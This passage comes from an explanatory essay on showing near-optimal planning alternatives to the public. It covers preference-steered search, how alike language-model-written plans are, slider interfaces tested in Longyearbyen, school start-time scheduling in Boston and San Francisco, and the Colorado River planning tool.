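- no heavy concentration of wind farms in one region;
- little new infrastructure overall;
- little reliance on large projects that need central planning;
- little use of hydrogen.

For each one, the computer picked the favourite at random from the 10% of designs (about 26) that did best on it.

The software marked a main component of a favourite as wanted if it was at least 15% above the average of the 260 designs, and as unwanted if it was at least 15% below. The favourite for spreading out wind farms had little onshore wind and a lot of offshore wind. The favourite for avoiding hydrogen had few electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen, but many solar farms and a larger grid.

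The second search used a new goal that penalised what earlier designs had used, penalised unwanted components and rewarded wanted ones, within the same cost limit. The program ran this search once for each favourite and once for all the features that did not contradict each other. Each of the six runs produced 45 designs, for a total of 270.

The researchers then scored every design on all five preferences, weighted equally, and counted those within 25% of the best score as a rough measure of how many could serve as a compromise. About 1% of the first set qualified, or roughly 3 designs, compared with about 18% of the second, or roughly 49. They also compared the qualifying design from each set that concentrated wind farms the least. Both had about 20 GW of onshore wind, but the design from the first set put most of it in two regions, while the other spread it much more evenly.

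The rise from 1% to 18% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers scored the designs on the same five preferences that had produced the favourites, so the share was likely to rise. The study does show that the feature-reading software could steer the search using five designs, each drawn at random from a good group, without access to the preferences themselves. Real people may be less consistent than a computer that applies one criterion at a time, and Lombardi and Pfenninger say that a field test with stakeholders is still needed.

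In the second round, slightly fewer designs met one preference, the wish for little new infrastructure, because the method pushes components up or down, and pushing some of them up means building more. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% made the software mark more features and recovered part of the loss, but then fewer designs avoided central planning.

The second set was also, in the researchers' words, "apparently less diverse overall". The method is meant to narrow the range of plans, but this becomes a problem if the first choice was a poor guide to what the person wants. Suppose the town's planner shows A, E and F, and the resident picks A because D is not there. Compared with the average of the six plans, A has 49% more wind, 56% less solar and 19% fewer imports. The software would mark all three differences and look for plans with more wind, less solar and fewer imports. Among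 the six plans, the best matches are C, A and B, in that order, and D comes near the bottom. The second round would therefore offer her more turbines when she wanted fewer. If the first menu had included D, she would have picked it, and the software would have looked for less wind and more solar.

The favourite for avoiding hydrogen carries a milder version of this risk. Nobody in the simulation asked for solar farms or a larger grid, but one randomly drawn design included them and the second search pursued them. A planner can limit the damage by leaving the first set open to everyone, reserving part of the second search for plans that are simply different, and asking people what they dislike about the plan they picked. Asking which plans they would refuse could make things worse in this example. The resident likes E least of the three plans on the menu, and because E has the least wind,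 refusing it would push the search further towards turbines.

### Plans written by language models

A council could also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write several plans, then use them as its list of options. Whether this works depends on how much the plans differ.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and had 25 language models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models gave the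 same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. Asking three companies' models for one plan each may therefore produce less variety than one might expect.

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how similar two really different answers to the same request would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also score above 0.8. Two answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, all of which the measure counts as similarity. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, though much less than 79% seems to imply.

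Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, as did 85.1% of the 617 that offered only one metaphor. Three of those 617 answers drawn at random would all use a river about 62% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. Neither study asked for plans, and a request that includes a town's actual figures might produce more or less variety.

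An idea that appears in 3% of answers has about a 78% chance of turning up at least once in 50, so asking for many plans can bring out rarer ideas. A planner could ask for 50 plans and use the max-min rule to pick three, much as modellers do with an optimisation model. The rule should compare the plans' contents, such as their shares of wind and solar, rather than their wording. Two plans in the same format can read almost alike even if one has 60% wind and the other 10%, and plans with identical numbers may read quite differently.

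Planners can also ask the model for variety. When it writes several plans in one answer, it can take the earlier ones into account, which it can't do across separate answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of answers, although wording also affects that measure. Their metaphor data offer a more direct clue. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model listed several metaphors without being asked for a list. Of the 37 different comparisons in the labels, 26 appeared only in those lists.

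However, the lists were fairly similar to one another. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers were mentioned 363 times in total, and at most 92 of those mentions came from single-metaphor answers, since all the other single-metaphor answers chose a river. The average list must therefore have included at least two of the three. Asking for a list probably gets people past the most common idea, but they may then see the same second and third ideas as everyone else who asks.

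Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. They see this as a reason for companies to change how they train the models, so that users don't have to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about prompting, which costs almost nothing and is open to anyone. Their reply is more useful to a council that can't retrain a model.

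Automated planning, an older branch of AI, has worked on a related problem called diverse planning. Its programs search for several different sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. The choice of distance measure matters here too. A program that compares only which actions two sequences contain would count building the grid connection before the turbines as the same plan as building it afterwards, even though the second order could leave finished turbines idle for a year.

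### Checking plans before choosing among them

Automated planning programs have a formal description of what each action requires and changes, so a checker can confirm that every step in a sequence is possible at that point. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* notes that in a convex optimisation model, blends of solved plans are also feasible and near-optimal, so thousands of blended designs need no separate check.

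A plan that a language model writes in prose comes with no comparable guarantee. The model may write that the plan meets demand and costs 4% more than the cheapest one, but that claim is also unverified text. One good plan is no evidence that the next will be good, so someone has to check each of them.

For the town, the planner could first take the numbers from the text and confirm that the shares add up to 100%. Next, the planner would enter them into the optimisation model as fixed values and let the program work out the rest. The program would either return a cost, which the planner can check against the cost slack, or report that no way of running the system meets the constraints. Finally, the planner would check what the model leaves out, such as whether the owner of the fields will sell.

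Plans that pass may still depend on the model's assumptions. The model of Portugal, for example, used the weather of a single year, 2016. Lombardi and colleagues describe studies that take a few promising plans and test how they would run under conditions not used to design them. Such tests are practical for a short list but may not be for hundreds of plans.

The basic check has to come before the selection. Suppose a language model proposes a plan G with 5% wind, 90% solar and 5% imports, but the town can't store enough energy for January. G is 160 away from A, so the max-min rule would pick G first and E next, and F would lose its place to a plan that can't work. Selecting for difference favors unusual plans, and unusual plans that haven't been checked are often mistakes. If the planner repairs G instead of dropping it, the distances have to be recalculated, because the repaired plan may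 be close to one already on the list.

A planner can avoid much of this by asking the language model what residents might want instead of asking it for plans. The language model might suggest that some residents would like as little wind as possible without importing more than 40% of the town's energy. The planner can then set the optimisation model to minimise wind, with imports limited to 40%. Of the six plans, D is the best fit.

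## Showing the plans so that people can explore them

A planner with a set of workable plans must also decide how to show them to people. For six plans, a table is enough. A resident can look down the wind column, find that D and E have the fewest turbines, and read across to see what they cost. The same kind of table for Bochum's 691 plans and eleven attributes would contain 7,601 numbers.

### Tables, ranges, lists and maps

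Modellers often shorten such a table by giving only the range of each quantity. In the town's six plans, wind runs from 10% to 62%, solar from 5% to 45% and imports from 20% to 70%. These ranges are correct, but a resident could easily conclude that the town can have 10% wind and 20% imports. That would take 70% solar, and the only plan with 10% wind has 70% imports. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, warn that readers can easily assume such ranges are achievable all at once. They also see no clear meaning in how often a value appears in a set of plans.

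Another kind of summary sorts technologies into those that every plan uses, those that no plan uses and those that are optional. All six of the town's plans import at least 20% of its energy, so residents learn that they probably can't avoid imports at this cost. Next they need to know which choices go together, which this summary doesn't show.

A parallel-coordinates plot keeps that information. It has one vertical axis for each quantity and draws each plan as a line that crosses every axis at the plan's value. The line for E would start at the bottom of the wind axis and end at the top of the imports axis, so readers could distinguish it from a plan with little of both. With hundreds of plans, the lines become hard to tell apart, and people need software that hides the plans they have ruled out. Water planners use such plots too, and the *Colorado River Basin Robustness Tradeoffs dashboard*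 links one to a second plot of the decisions behind each policy.

A ranked list is easier to read, but the ranks don't show how close the plans are, as at Bochum. The resident who minds both wind and imports ranks D first, B second and A third. D's lead over B is seven times B's lead over A, but the list shows each as one place. Printing the scores beside the ranks would fix this.

Fact sheets usually describe one technology at a time. This works for questions such as how much land a solar farm uses, but a plan's performance depends on how its parts work together. Residents of an Arctic town can't easily learn from a sheet on solar panels what else they would have to build to get through the winter.

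Unlike these formats, a map shows where things would go, which may be the main question for the people under the ridge. *From information to participation* (Schroth, 2014) studied interactive landscape images in several planning processes. In one of them, overlaying maps of different stakeholders' interests helped opposing parties reach a consensus. The images did not bring extra benefits throughout the study, so a planner can't count on a map to settle a dispute, but it can at least show people whether they disagree about the same piece of land.

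### Sliders that stay within feasible limits

Sliders let people ask for a plan that isn't on any list, but it is hard to stop them from asking for an impossible one, such as a plan with 10% wind and 20% imports.

*Near-optimal water management to improve multi-objective decision making* (Rosenberg, 2012) describes a way for people to explore near-optimal water plans. The computer works out the range of values that one decision can take while the plan stays near-optimal. The user picks a value, the computer works out the remaining range for the next decision, and so on until every decision has a value. Rosenberg compares this to a control panel with parallel sliders. He demonstrated it for Amman, Jordan, with 18 possible actions to add or save water and two goals, a low expected cost and a low variance of cost. In his 2017 software record on HydroShare, an online archive for water models,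 he adds that the tools should help people bring up issues the model lacks, so that the modeller can include them.

Suppose the town's website has a slider for wind and a slider for solar, imports make up the rest, and people may choose any blend of the six plans. At first, wind can be set anywhere from 10% to 62%. If the resident sets it to 20%, solar can go from about 17% to 40%. If she then picks 40%, imports make up the other 40%, and she has reached D, her favourite, in two steps. But if her neighbour goes first and sets solar to 45%, wind has to be 35%, because F is the only plan with that much solar. In a meeting, the person who moves the first slider would have the most influence.

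Another design lets people move any slider at any time while the others stay where they are. After each move, the computer recalculates how far every slider can go. This treats the sliders equally, but it can keep people from finding a plan they would prefer. Suppose the resident starts from A, the least-cost plan, with 60% wind and 10% solar. She can't raise solar, because no blend has 60% wind and more than 10% solar. She can lower wind to about 45%, but imports rise to about 45% and the cost to about 103. By her own measure that plan scores 123.6, worse than A's 121. Lowering solar also gives a worse score. Since every move she can make from A leaves her worse off, she might reasonably conclude that A is best, although D scores 119.

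A user caught in such a trap can escape if the website offers several starting plans, or if the other sliders shift to make room for the one she drags. Planners who use sliders because a short list leaves out some plans should test for these traps, since users can't notice them.

### How the numbers beside the sliders are estimated

People also need to see how each setting would affect costs, emissions and other outcomes. Running the full model after every change would take too long. Lau and colleagues needed about 600 seconds per plan for a model of New England's electricity system.

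They blend plans that the computer has already solved. For example, a blend of 60% D, 20% E and 20% F has 21% wind, 37% solar and 42% imports, and costs at most 107. The blended figures are exact for quantities that depend only on what the town builds, such as the area under solar panels, but not for those that depend on how the town runs its equipment from hour to hour. This is because the program averages the three plans' operating schedules, when it could have worked out a better one for the blended system.

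The cost estimated from the averaged schedule may be too high but not too low, because that schedule is one possible way to run the system and the cheapest way can only cost the same or less. The emissions estimate can be wrong in either direction, because the model doesn't minimise emissions.

To measure the errors, Lau and colleagues solved for 200 alternative plans within 10% of the least cost, made 50 random blends of them and ran the full model on each. Making all 50 blends took 0.03 seconds. The estimates overstated the cost of the whole system by about 3% on average and by 7% at worst. Most emissions estimates were within 10% of the true figure, with several outliers. Estimates for single regions were less reliable.

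An average error of 3% is small for most purposes, but with a cost slack of 10% it is a large part of the range. A blend shown on screen at 8% above the least cost might really be only 5% above it. This makes expensive-looking blends seem slightly worse than they are, so someone on a tight budget may reject a plan she could afford. Lau and colleagues suggest running the full model on any plan that people settle on, so that they have the correct figures before committing to it.

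### The Longyearbyen study

Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, let residents of Longyearbyen use such sliders. Longyearbyen is a settlement on Svalbard, about 950 km north of mainland Norway, with no power line to anywhere else. It switched from coal to diesel, and the community council has a plan for replacing the diesel. The researchers reused the computer model behind that plan.

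The Longyearbyen researchers solved the model 56,050 times, at cost slacks from zero to 125%. An earlier study that used the same method to map a near-optimal space needed only 150 runs, because its aim was to find the edges. The Longyearbyen study needed more because the researchers also wanted solved designs throughout the interior, so that there would always be some near a user's choice.

The screen had five sliders, for investment in:

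- wind power;
- solar power;
- imported green fuels (ammonia, biogas and wood pellets);
- heat storage;
- hydrogen equipment.

Users could move one slider at a time while the other four stayed fixed. After each move, the computer solved two small problems per slider to find the lowest and highest values it could take, and shaded the values outside that range red. A mark on each slider showed the least-cost setting. The screen also had buttons that found the design with the lowest value of a chosen metric, so users could get out if they were stuck like the resident at A.

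Seven metrics changed as the sliders moved. For a design the computer hadn't solved, the program found six solved designs that surrounded it, because enclosing a point takes six others in five dimensions, just as it takes three on a flat map. The program then averaged the six designs' metrics, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

Over five days in March 2024, the researchers approached people in the grocery store, two cafés, the library and the university centre, avoiding tourists. In total, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, submitted a design, and fewer than five gave up. Afterwards, participants named the metrics they had prioritised and the extra cost they would accept. The researchers asked for up to three metrics, but some people named more.

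| Metric | What the number measured | Participants who said they prioritised it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | diesel burned | 69% |
| Vulnerability | a weighted score, explained below | 49.2% |
| Electricity price | cost of supplying one more unit of electricity | 47% |
| Visual impact | wind power capacity | 25.4% |
| System cost | percentage above the least cost | 24.6% |
| Heat price | cost of supplying one more unit of heat | 21.4% |
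| Land use | area needed for energy equipment | 15.9% |

The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest one, and the mean was 81% more. When the researchers asked participants directly how much extra cost they would accept, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%.

The median investments in wind and green fuels were close to their least-cost levels. The least-cost design included no solar power or hydrogen storage, but most participants invested considerable sums in both. People disagreed a good deal about every technology.

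People who said they had prioritised a metric got a better average value on it than people who hadn't, for every metric except heat price. Vågerö and colleagues take this as a sign that the interface works, and it is some evidence that people could use the sliders to move towards what they wanted. But people named their priorities after they had submitted a design and seen its metrics, so some may have described what they got rather than what they had wanted. Asking them both before and after the session would show how many changed their answers.

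### Why the chosen designs cost so much

These results could mean that people reject least-cost planning. Participants could see the cheapest setting on every slider, and most moved away from it. Their choices also fit their stated concerns, which random slider movements wouldn't produce. People who prioritised emissions tended to invest more in solar power, and people who prioritised visual impact tended to invest less in wind.

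The pattern shows that people cared about things besides cost, but it doesn't show that they would pay 91% more for them. Several other explanations could account for much of that figure.

Participants may not have felt the cost as their own, because a percentage above the least cost of a whole energy system is hard to connect to a household's bill. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that future studies show it as a personal cost. The gap between 91% and 15% fits this explanation well, since people gave the much lower figure when asked what they would accept.

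Subsidies may have had a similar effect. The Norwegian government heavily subsidises the community, so some participants may have reasonably assumed that the state would pay. If so, the result would be different in a town that pays for its own power stations, and repeating the study in one would test this.

The electricity price on the screen may also have misled people. The researchers calculated it with the investments already fixed, so it measured the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity and left out the cost of building the system. With many more solar panels and more storage, the town would need expensive back-up fuel less often, so the displayed price could fall while the total cost rose. Nearly half of the participants prioritised the electricity price, and those who followed this number may have thought they were keeping bills down. This may partly explain why people who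 cared about prices chose such expensive systems, which Vågerö and colleagues find striking.

The range of the sliders also matters. A higher cost limit lets all five sliders move further, so most of the designs within reach were expensive. If the set of designs grew evenly in all five directions as the limit rose, half of them would cost at least 109% more than the cheapest, and only about one in 40,000 would be within 15%. Cheap designs can't be that rare, because the set stops growing in some directions, since investment can't fall below zero. But someone who ignored cost would probably still have landed on an expensive design. The researchers could estimate how expensive by drawing designs at random, which would make the 91% easier to interpret.

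The starting position may also have affected the result through anchoring, the pull of a first value on the final choice. Vågerö and colleagues write in a figure caption that the starting position "was chosen at random", and in the discussion that all participants had the same arbitrary starting point. They probably drew one point at random and used it for everyone, since they suggest that future studies could draw a different one for each person. If so, any pull acted on all 126 people in the same direction, and averaging over participants can't cancel it out. The article doesn't give the cost of the starting design, so readers can't tell whether the pull was towards expensive systems.

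Blending can help show what a participant meant. Lau and colleagues use it to see which plans remain under a tighter budget. A blend of 60% of a plan that costs 10% more and 40% of the least-cost plan costs at most 6% more. If someone in Longyearbyen chose a design that cost 91% more than the cheapest one but said she would accept 15%, the program could show her a design about a sixth of the way from the cheapest one to hers. It would cost at most about 15% more and would differ from the cheapest design in the same directions as her own. If she preferred it, her expensive choice was probably a misunderstanding, but if she still wanted her original design, her 15% was probably about her own money.

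Until somebody runs such a test, the study supports the fairly modest conclusion that residents of Longyearbyen wanted more solar power and storage than a least-cost plan contains, and said they would accept a moderate extra cost to improve on their priorities. The 91% isn't a good guide to how much slack a modeller should allow.

### What the vulnerability score rewarded

The vulnerability metric deserves a closer look, because almost half of the participants prioritised it and the researchers set its weights themselves. The formula is

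V = 1 − (0.2c + 0.5d + 0.1e + 0.2f).

Here c is the share of energy that does not depend on the weather, and d is the share that the town does not import. The term e is higher when the system uses fewer kinds of technology, and f is higher when it stores more heat, up to about two weeks of winter demand. A lower V is better.

The four ingredients come from the community's energy plan, but the weights reflect the researchers' view of which matter most. Suppose a participant replaces imported fuel that supplies a tenth of the town's energy with wind and solar power. The import term lowers V by 0.05 and the weather term raises it by 0.02, so V falls by 0.03 and the design looks safer. If the researchers had swapped those two weights, the same change would have raised V by 0.03 and made the design look riskier.

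Participants who prioritised vulnerability tended to invest more in heat storage and in wind and solar power. Those investments improve the vulnerability score under the formula, so we may learn little from this result about how residents themselves think about blackouts. The screen would have misled someone who fears a windless week in January more than a delayed fuel ship. A planner could let people set the formula's weights themselves, or show its four parts separately, but this would add numbers to a screen that already has seven.

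### Who took part, and what they couldn't choose

The sessions typically lasted 5 to 20 minutes. The researchers laid out an information sheet, but as far as they know nobody read it. People asked questions instead, and one of the researchers was always there to answer. This was probably more useful than a sheet, but a council that puts the same sliders on its website, without an expert to answer questions, may get different results.

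The group matched the town fairly well in age, sex and citizenship, but less well in occupation. About 16% worked in professional, scientific and technical jobs, compared with 4.8% in the town, and 7% worked in hotels and restaurants, compared with 16.8%. Their median income was also lower, at 500,000 kroner compared with 779,400, partly because the group included students.

Some participants wanted options that the sliders didn't offer. One wrote that they couldn't choose the solution they wanted, a complete return to coal. Others asked for nuclear power, geothermal energy or lower consumption. The researchers had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too large for the town.

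These reasons are defensible, but they affect how to count the answers. A person who wants coal and submits a design with wind and solar power has only chosen the least bad option available, and the averages treat that design like any other. Only the written comments show that the person wanted something else. A "none of these" button, with a space for the reason, would have recorded this for everyone. Lower consumption is different because nothing rules it out. Vågerö and colleagues would like to add it, but they point out that a slider for it would have to show what people would give up.

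### Sliders against four fixed scenarios

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people understood the choices better or worse than they would have with a leaflet. Some participants wrote that the tool was insightful or made them think, and a few worried about its complexity.

Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019), in *Are Interactive Web-Tools for Environmental Scenario Visualization Worth the Effort?*, compared an interactive tool with a static web page. In May 2018 they recruited people in German-speaking Switzerland who didn't work or study in the energy sector, and 313 remained after they removed 23 inattentive participants. Half used the interactive tool, which had sliders for 13 ways to meet the country's electricity demand in 2035 and showed seven kinds of impact, such as air pollution and cost. The other half saw a web page with four fixed scenarios, each a screenshot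 of the same tool with a title and a short description.

Everyone then answered seven true-or-false questions and could use the website while answering. One statement was that the impact on local air pollution is low in any scenario. The group with four fixed scenarios averaged 4.03 right answers and 1.57 wrong ones, and the group with sliders averaged 3.54 right and 2.10 wrong. Both groups chose "don't know" about equally often.

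The half-question gap is modest, and the test probably favoured the fixed scenarios. To check a statement about "any scenario", people with four scenarios had to look at four pictures, while people with sliders had to think of a scenario that might disprove it and then build it. The quiz measured how well people could look things up, and Xexakis and Trutnevyte deliberately did not ask them to choose a plan. Someone with sliders who scores worse on the quiz might still find a plan that suits her better, because she can build one that isn't among the four.

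More worryingly, people with sliders made more mistakes but rated their understanding of the information about as highly as the other group did. The two groups also reported similar trust and engagement, and both spent roughly six minutes on the website. The favourable comments from Longyearbyen are therefore weak evidence that participants understood the trade-offs, particularly as many sessions there were nearly as short.

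The Swiss tool had 13 sliders and simply added up the electricity from each source. The Longyearbyen tool had five and allowed only designs that a full model had solved, or blends of them. Its users could also ask a researcher for help, and they lived with the energy system being planned. These differences should make the Longyearbyen tool easier to use, so the Swiss result may overstate the problem. Giving half of the Longyearbyen participants four fixed designs instead would have shown, with little extra work, whether the problem occurred there too.

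Xexakis and Trutnevyte review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In a study on land use, people found it harder to weigh trade-offs with interactive tools. An Australian study found that people's preferences for energy technologies were more consistent with an interactive tool than with a table of information. In another study, people who used an online tool were better at identifying the appliance with the lowest lifetime cost than people who saw slides. Xexakis and Trutnevyte suspect that sliders work better when the task has only one or two objectives, or when people have spent a few hours with the material beforehand. Both explanations seem plausible, but they proposed them after seeing their own results and didn't test them.

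They suggest combining the two formats by showing people a few contrasting scenarios first and then letting them build their own. In the town, the planner could show A, E and F, explain each in a sentence or two, and let people start the sliders from whichever they like best. This would help with the trap at A, since a resident could compare where she ends up from different starting plans. People may still end up choosing plans closer to the examples, so the planner should vary which example comes first.

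## Using a menu in a decision that counts

Residents of Longyearbyen designed energy systems that nobody was going to build. In a real decision, the people who lose out can complain, sue or vote against whoever chose the plan, and a plan is useful only if it survives their opposition. Boston and San Francisco offer a good comparison, because some of the same researchers helped both cities design new school start times, but only San Francisco kept its new schedule.

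### Boston's optimised schedule

A school district saves money when one bus can serve several schools in a morning. If three schools need ten buses each and all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they start far enough apart, the same ten buses can serve all three. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that many districts spread out their start times for this reason. They also have to weigh goals that compete with cost, such as the health of teenagers, who suffer from early starts.

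In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for better ways to design bus routes and adjust school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won, according to Eger, Hanlon and Martin (2020). UVA Darden, the business school where team member Arthur Delarue now teaches, credits the new routes with taking 50 buses off the road.

The researchers then worked out a start time for each school. The Boston School Committee approved the new schedule unanimously. Parents, community groups and city councillors complained, and two weeks after the vote the district announced it was shelving the plan.

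In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say that the plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded from the process. Sébastien Martin worked on the Boston project, so he was in a position to know, but families may simply have objected to the new times. When a school moves from 8:30 to 7:30, families have to rearrange their work and childcare, and showing them three schedules beforehand would not have changed that. A menu would have helped only if it contained a schedule that upset fewer people, or if people accept a loss more readily once they have seen the alternatives.

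### San Francisco's thousands of schedules

Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describe how they helped San Francisco's public school district change the schedule of all 133 schools. The district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help in December 2020. A new California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30, and the district had until autumn 2022 to comply. Before the pandemic, its schools had used as many as 18 start times.

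For San Francisco, the researchers first simplified the bus calculation to a much rougher estimate of transport costs. The computer could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with about 30 minutes in Boston. The estimate only had to be accurate enough to rule out schedules that would far exceed the bus budget.

Drossman and colleagues use an even simpler stand-in for bus costs in a small, ten-school version of the problem. They count the students who start in each time slot and try to keep the largest count low. This works for the three schools above because it favours three different start times, as a full count of buses would. It would be less reliable in a district where most students at some schools walk.

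The district could give each school one of three start times: 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. By law, only schools for younger children could start at 7:50. Three options for each of 133 schools make about 3 × 10⁶³ possible schedules, and the researchers used their fast model to find a few thousand good ones. In an early summary of the work, Lian describes a way to generate a large set of diverse, near-optimal solutions, which is effectively MGA, though Lian doesn't call it that.

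Officials then explored the schedules in a Google spreadsheet, where they could tick boxes to add requirements and see the best schedules that met them. This let them consider factors that a bus-cost model doesn't include. The schedule they chose, for example, gives many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time, so that their teachers can attend training together.

The district settled on its new start times by April 2021 and introduced them that August, a year before the law required it to. The researchers estimated the savings on buses at nearly $5.5 million a year.

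### Better tools or faster algorithms?

Delarue and colleagues conclude from the project that it is generally more important to invest in better interactive tools than in faster algorithms. They support this with a simple mathematical model of two teams with different expertise. Only the officials know what the district needs, and only the researchers can compute a schedule. Each team spends much of its time waiting for the other, so making either team faster helps less than making the teams less dependent on each other.

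If the officials sent each new requirement to the researchers and saw the result at a weekly meeting, they could try about 17 schedules between December and April. Doubling the speed of the algorithm would save 15 minutes a week, but they could still try only about 17. With the spreadsheet, they could try that many in an afternoon.

But the spreadsheet was practical only because the researchers had already cut the computing time from half an hour to less than a minute. If officials had needed to wait 30 minutes after each tick, they would probably have gone back to weekly meetings. So the lesson seems right for a team whose model runs in seconds, but a team with a slow model may need a faster one first. Lau and colleagues had the same problem with an energy model that took 600 seconds to run, and they solved it by blending finished plans.

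A chatbot could make officials even less dependent on researchers. Drossman and colleagues tested this with two language models. One played a principal, parent or administrator with hidden preferences, and the other used optimisation software to look for a schedule that suited that person. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the second model found the best possible schedule for its partner 65% of the time, compared with 17% when it was limited to a single exchange. Chatbots that the researchers had tailored to the problem needed fewer exchanges than general-purpose ones, though the gap was smaller with newer models.

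This result supports showing people a proposal and letting them react, since the simulated stakeholders had tried to share everything relevant at the start and still did much better after several rounds. However, each had fixed preferences and faced no opponents, so the experiment didn't test Boston's problem, which was that thousands of families wanted incompatible things.

### Other reasons San Francisco might have succeeded

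The legal deadline is the most obvious rival explanation for the different outcomes. Boston could keep its old schedule, and did. San Francisco couldn't, because some of its schools started earlier than the new law allowed, so opponents of the proposed schedule had to argue for a different change. But the law doesn't fully explain what San Francisco did, because the district could have moved only the schools that started too early, and it changed the schedules of all 133 a year before the deadline.

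The pandemic probably helped too. Students were learning from home in the 2020–2021 school year, so families had no current morning routine to disrupt when the district announced new times. Delarue describes the reopening as a chance to start with a clean slate. In Boston, by contrast, start times had not changed for decades.

Two cities are too few to separate these causes from the effect of the spreadsheet. Without a third case, such as a district that used the same tool with no deadline and with its schools open, my interpretation would be mostly guesswork.

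The deadline is probably why San Francisco got a new schedule at all, and the tool plausibly explains how officials could settle on this one within four months.

Accounts also differ on who used the spreadsheet. Drossman and colleagues write that principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explored the trade-offs. INFORMS, the publisher, mentions district leaders in its announcement, *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), and UVA Darden mentions policymakers. The difference matters because parents were among those who complained in Boston. If only officials used the spreadsheet, it may have led them to a better schedule, but it can't have made parents feel included.

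Most of the evidence, including the reported savings, comes from the people who designed the system. The savings also don't show that the menu worked, since replacing up to 18 start times with three well-spaced ones would probably have made buses easier to reuse no matter who picked the schedule.

The researchers also cite a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022 as evidence that the approach worked, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student project on the same schedule change, analysed 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly better than neutral. It depended heavily on whether parents got the start time they wanted:

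| Start time the parent got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these three groups cover everyone who answered, an overall average of 3.26 means that between 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. Assigning times at random would be expected to give a third of them their first choice. But the survey took place a year after the change, so some parents may have come to prefer the time they were used to. Parents who got their third choice were unhappy even though officials had chosen from thousands of schedules, so a good menu reduces the number of people who lose out but does little for those who still do.

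### The Colorado River's public planning tool

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states. Its flow has been declining for more than 25 years, and the states disagree about who should use less. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin. The current rules for the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the reservoirs, began work on new rules in 2023.

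That December, the agency opened a website where anyone could design and test a set of rules. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, users combined a rule for releasing water from Lake Powell with a rule for delivering water to the Lower Basin. The built-in options allowed up to 48 combinations, which users could customise. The website ran each strategy through the agency's own simulation of the river, under more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, future demand and starting conditions. Users could then compare hundreds of strategies, including some the agency had loaded in advance. If someone's idea didn't fit the built-in options, the agency offered to model it separately. Participants at Bochum had no such alternative when the researchers left out their suggestions for lack of data.

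All strategies were anonymous, so users couldn't tell whether one came from another user or from the agency. This let a state's negotiator test an idea her state publicly opposed. It also meant that the number of similar strategies wasn't a measure of support, because 50 of them might have come from one person.

Before a major decision, a federal agency publishes an environmental impact statement (EIS), which compares the alternatives and their effects. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) explains that use of the web tool didn't count as formal input, but that insights from more than 500 strategies on it helped to inform the alternatives. The agency's *Alternatives Development* calls the tool central to its work with states, tribes and other groups on their proposals, and counts over 60 meetings between March and October 2024. The tool's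 influence is hard to measure, because a feature of an alternative might have come from the website, a letter or a meeting.

### What happened to the river's menu

The Upper and Lower Basin states submitted separate proposals in March 2024, three months after the tool opened, and revised them about nine months later. The agency concluded that neither side's proposals were a suitable basis for running the two reservoirs together. In 2025, all seven states considered a shared concept but didn't fully agree on it.

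In January 2026 the agency published a draft impact statement with five alternatives, including one based on that concept. It did not say which it preferred. The states missed a federal deadline in February, as reported in KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The website closed in March.

The final statement, published on 31 July, added a sixth alternative, which the agency preferred. It sets limits for ten years, and the government will issue detailed rules within them, normally every two years. Lake Powell may release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and the Lower Basin may face cuts of up to 3 million. The Upper Basin would make only voluntary contributions of up to 200,000. In effect, the agency replaced the choice among five plans with a range of settings that it will adjust later. Colorado's lead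 negotiator, Becky Mitchell, had already objected to constant two-yearly negotiations, according to Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026).

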